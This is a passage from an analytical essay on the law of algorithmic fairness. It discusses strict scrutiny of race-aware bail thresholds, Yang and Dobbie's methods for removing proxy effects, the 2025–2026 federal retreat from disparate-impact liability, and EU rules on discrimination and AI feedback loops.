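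Strict scrutiny is the obstacle for courts and police, and it has become a bigger one since Huq wrote. His comparison with affirmative action relied on *Fisher v. University of Texas* (2016), which allowed a university to consider applicants' race. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found that their goals were too vague to measure, that race counted against some applicants, and that the programmes had no logical end point.

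Huq's proposal does better than Harvard's on some of these points. Spillover harms can be measured in principle, though hardly anyone has measured them. His formula also has a natural end point, since the two thresholds become equal once detention does the same harm to both groups. And because bail isn't a competition for a fixed number of places, a court can release one defendant without having to jail another.

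It would almost certainly fail anyway. The Court said its precedents recognised only two interests strong enough to justify race-based government action outside university admissions: remedying specific, identified violations of the law, and preventing serious and imminent danger in prisons. Reducing racial stratification in general is not one of them. A narrow exception might survive if a county had unlawfully detained Black defendants and a court ordered a temporary correction for that county alone. But that would remedy a proven wrong by the county, whereas Huq has a forward-looking policy in mind.

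Huq also raises the possibility that a machine could set different thresholds for Black and white defendants without any official having chosen to. This might happen if it had data on every cost of detention and was instructed to maximise social welfare. The absence of a deliberate choice is unlikely to persuade a court, because officials would know what the rule did once it was in use, and some jailed defendants would have been released had they been of another race.

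### Remedies that avoid using a person's race

Whether the law would allow a method depends largely on where the method uses race. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie propose using race while building a model but never when scoring a person. Other methods use race only to check results.

| Remedy | Where it uses race |
|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for each group | In every decision |
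| Yang and Dobbie's methods | In building the model |
| Choosing among race-neutral models by their effects | In comparing the models |
| Thresholds based on neighbourhood or income | Possibly in choosing the rule |
| Hashimoto and colleagues' limit on the worst-off users' loss | Nowhere |

Choosing among models is probably the safest way for an institution to act on long-run evidence. Two bail scores can be equally accurate overall and still lead a court to detain different people. The court could run both on past cases, compare how many people of each race would be detained under each, and adopt the one with less disparity. If it had records of later jobs and arrests, it could compare those as well. A lender could use Weber and colleagues' ELF similarly, since it checks a group's later outcomes before approving a model, and the model itself doesn't have to use the applicant's race.

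An institution should compare models before anyone's result depends on the choice. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had done well, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would expose it to a disparate impact claim. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

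A court could also base thresholds on neighbourhood or income, and Huq suggested something similar. Suppose it raises the threshold for minor offences from 20% to 35% in areas where many residents have been to prison, and 60% of Black defendants and 10% of white defendants live in those areas. Among defendants with a 30% risk, the court would then release 60% of those who are Black and 10% of those who are white. This would reach many of the people Huq wants to reach, but if his figures are right, the court would still jail the other 40% of Black defendants at this risk level, even though detaining them does more harm than good.

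How well neighbourhood substitutes for race depends on where the spillovers come from. Neighbourhood is the better guide if they come from concentrated imprisonment, which leaves an area short of parents and earners, but it misses much of the harm if they come from a stereotype applied to Black men wherever they live. A court could also assess the harm directly by recording whether a defendant has children at home or supports a relative, and raise the threshold for jailing those who do. This would answer the complaint that a white father is disadvantaged by a group average, although a childless defendant might reasonably object to being jailed because he has no children.

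The legal risk depends on why the court adopts the rule. *Feeney* protects officials who act in spite of a racial effect, but a court that picked neighbourhoods because of their racial make-up could be accused of using them as a stand-in for race. Recent cases are somewhat reassuring. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a selective Virginia high school's policy of reserving places for top students from every middle school in its area, even though the policy was partly meant to make the intake more diverse, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The safest rule would be one the court could justify by the harm it prevents, whatever its effect on racial disparities.

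### Using race to remove its influence

Yang and Dobbie start from the fact that leaving race out of a model doesn't remove its influence. When race predicts an outcome and correlates with another input, that input absorbs some of race's predictive power. They call this a proxy effect. The weight on an input such as a criminal record becomes

weight without race = weight with race included + (effect of race × how strongly a record predicts race)

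Their invented example has 100 defendants, half Black and half white, and the only input besides race is whether a person has a criminal record. With race in the model, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted chance of missing a court date, and being Black adds 33.0. With race left out, a record adds 70.7 points. The extra 16.6 points are the proxy effect. The figures imply that 40 of the 50 Black defendants have a record, compared with 15 of the 50 white defendants, so the extra points fall mainly on Black defendants.

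One of their solutions is to build the model with race included, so that the weight on a record (54.1 points) excludes the effect of race, and then score everyone using the same average value for race. The other is to estimate the weights from white defendants alone and apply them to everybody. In both, people with the same record get the same score. The last row of the table is calculated from the counts that the example implies.

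| Method | Predicted risk without a record | Predicted risk with a record | Average prediction (Black / white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave race out | 11% | 82% | 67% / 32% |
| Include race, then give everyone its average value | 20% | 74% | 64% / 37% |
| Use white defendants' weights for everyone | 0% | 67% | 53% / 20% |

If the court detains everyone with a predicted risk above 75%, it jails all 55 people with a record if it leaves race out, but nobody if it uses either of Yang and Dobbie's methods. But if it has 55 jail cells and fills them with the highest scorers, all three methods pick the same people, because each ranks a person with a record above one without. The methods can change the ranking only when the model has several inputs and race affects some weights more than others.

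None of the three scores is calibrated by race in this example, since 80% of the Black defendants and 20% of the white ones actually miss court. Removing the proxy effect moves the average predictions further from those rates. Someone who thinks a score should mean the same thing for every group would count this as a defect, while Yang and Dobbie accept it to avoid judging people by their race.

One proposal is to use white defendants' weights for everyone where biased policing may have distorted Black defendants' records. This is only a partial answer, because if police arrest Black people more readily, a record is less informative about a Black defendant than about a white one. In the example, the actual rate of missed court dates is about 38 percentage points higher for Black defendants with a record than for those without one, and 67 points higher among white defendants. Using the white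 weight for everyone treats the distorted records as if they were as informative as the accurate ones.

Yang and Dobbie tested their methods on 264,379 Black and white men whom New York City courts had released before trial between 2008 and 2013. Every input they examined correlated with race, including age, charges and past convictions, so a model that excluded all such inputs would have no inputs left. Leaving out race itself changed the individual weights only slightly. Without it, being ten years older lowered the predicted chance of missing court by 2.8 points instead of 2.6. They still report that both methods would lead to substantially fewer Black defendants being detained than common algorithms would. The data include only people whom judges chose to release, so the study couldn't test the methods on the defendants judges considered most dangerous.

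The same data show why using race, as Huq argues for, can backfire. Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same recorded characteristics. A model that used race in scoring would add those points to every Black defendant's predicted risk. Yang and Dobbie's methods use race to correct the other weights and then discard it.

They argue that this is lawful because no defendant's score depends on that defendant's race. Courts haven't applied strict scrutiny to every official use of racial information. A federal court upheld questions about race in the census, for example, and the Supreme Court has said that awareness of race in drawing electoral districts doesn't trigger strict scrutiny by itself. On this view, using racial data to build a model is more like collecting it in a census than like granting a racial preference.

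The argument still looks reasonable after the Harvard decision, which concerned universities that gave weight to an individual applicant's race. An opponent could reply that the designer looked at race to change who goes to jail, but the purpose is to stop race from affecting the result, which is also the stated purpose of the classification rule. The proposal is much easier to defend than two thresholds, though a cautious court might still want a ruling before adopting it.

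Yang and Dobbie's method doesn't test long-run effects, however. They accept whatever racial gap remains after they remove the proxy effects, because they don't consider it unwarranted. They don't count the harm that detention does to families, or ask whether the detentions their method prevents would have helped or hurt Black residents. A court could build its score their way and then use Huq's test to set a single threshold.

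### The federal retreat from disparate impact

*Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It required agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability and to review their pending cases, including those on credit and housing. Agencies also had to review existing court orders and settlements that relied on the theory.

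The order argues that equal treatment guarantees opportunity, not equal outcomes. It contends that businesses facing liability for unequal results will consider race to avoid lawsuits, and so will discriminate. This concern is serious, and New Haven's treatment of its firefighters is a fair example. But the order also describes any difference in outcomes as creating a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination "in certain circumstances". It leaves out that an employer normally isn't liable if business necessity justifies the policy, as Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains. Comparing race-neutral alternatives also doesn't require hiring by quota.

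In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights accuses the administration of misunderstanding the law. It objects that the order pushes agencies to drop new cases and to ask courts to lift settlements and injunctions that earlier plaintiffs won.

Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate impact claims, provided the plaintiff shows that the policy caused the disparity. Workers and tenants can therefore still sue without the government's help, though they may find it harder to get evidence about a company's software without a federal investigation.

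The change matters more for criminal justice. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which many police forces and courts do. The statute covers only intentional discrimination, but for decades federal regulations also prohibited methods with a discriminatory effect. The Department of Justice (2025) removed those provisions from its own regulations in a final rule effective December 10, 2025. It argued that they went beyond what Congress enacted and, citing the Harvard decision, that they pressed funding recipients to engage in racial balancing.

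After the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001, private plaintiffs could not enforce these regulations. Only the federal government could, and it has now given up that power over recipients of Justice Department money. A person harmed by a police force's biased but well-meant algorithm must therefore rely mainly on the Constitution, which requires proof of intent, and on whatever state law provides. Huq considered a similar position hopeless in 2019.

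According to Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, the department rescinded the rule without first inviting public comment. The law firm also notes that the rescission is in tension with the Attorney General's July 2025 guidance, which advised recipients of federal funds to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. That guidance addressed criteria that act as proxies for race. An agency might therefore have to study its algorithm's racial effects to show that it isn't secretly favouring a minority, but have no duty under Title VI to reduce an unintended burden on one.

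The executive order directs the Attorney General to seek the same change in every agency's Title VI regulations. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) made the change in a final rule published on June 11, 2026, giving much the same reasons as the Justice Department. A future administration could try to restore the old provisions, but it would have to persuade courts that Title VI authorises them. The Supreme Court expressed doubt about that in *Sandoval*, and judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024.

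Many states have their own disparate impact laws, and the order instructs the Attorney General to look for grounds on which federal law might override them. Some states have also tried to regulate algorithms directly. Colorado's 2024 artificial intelligence act defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment, but the legislature postponed the act before it took effect. Even a law like this addresses the disparity a decision produces, not what happens to the group over the following years.

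### European Union law and feedback loops

The European Union also distinguishes between unequal treatment and unequal effects, but it prohibits both more evenly. Its Race Equality Directive of 2000 bans direct discrimination, or treating someone less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin. It also bans indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage. An institution can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive applies to employment, education, social protection, and goods and services such as housing. Policing and bail, the subjects of Huq's proposal, largely fall outside it.

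The directive also lets member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to race. This allows more group-specific remedies than American law does, within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in promotions. A fixed second threshold for one ethnic group could fail for a similar reason.

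The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in explicitly regulating feedback loops. It classes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement as high-risk. If such a system keeps learning after release, the provider must design it to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. The act also allows providers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. Yang and Dobbie's methods would require such data.

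Most of the act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

The duty would fit predictive policing well but other feedback loops less well. If a bank uses a fixed model for a year and then replaces it with one trained on the first model's loans, it is unclear whether either model "continues to learn". The duty may also miss loops in which being refused a loan changes the applicants themselves, because the bank's records can then be accurate.
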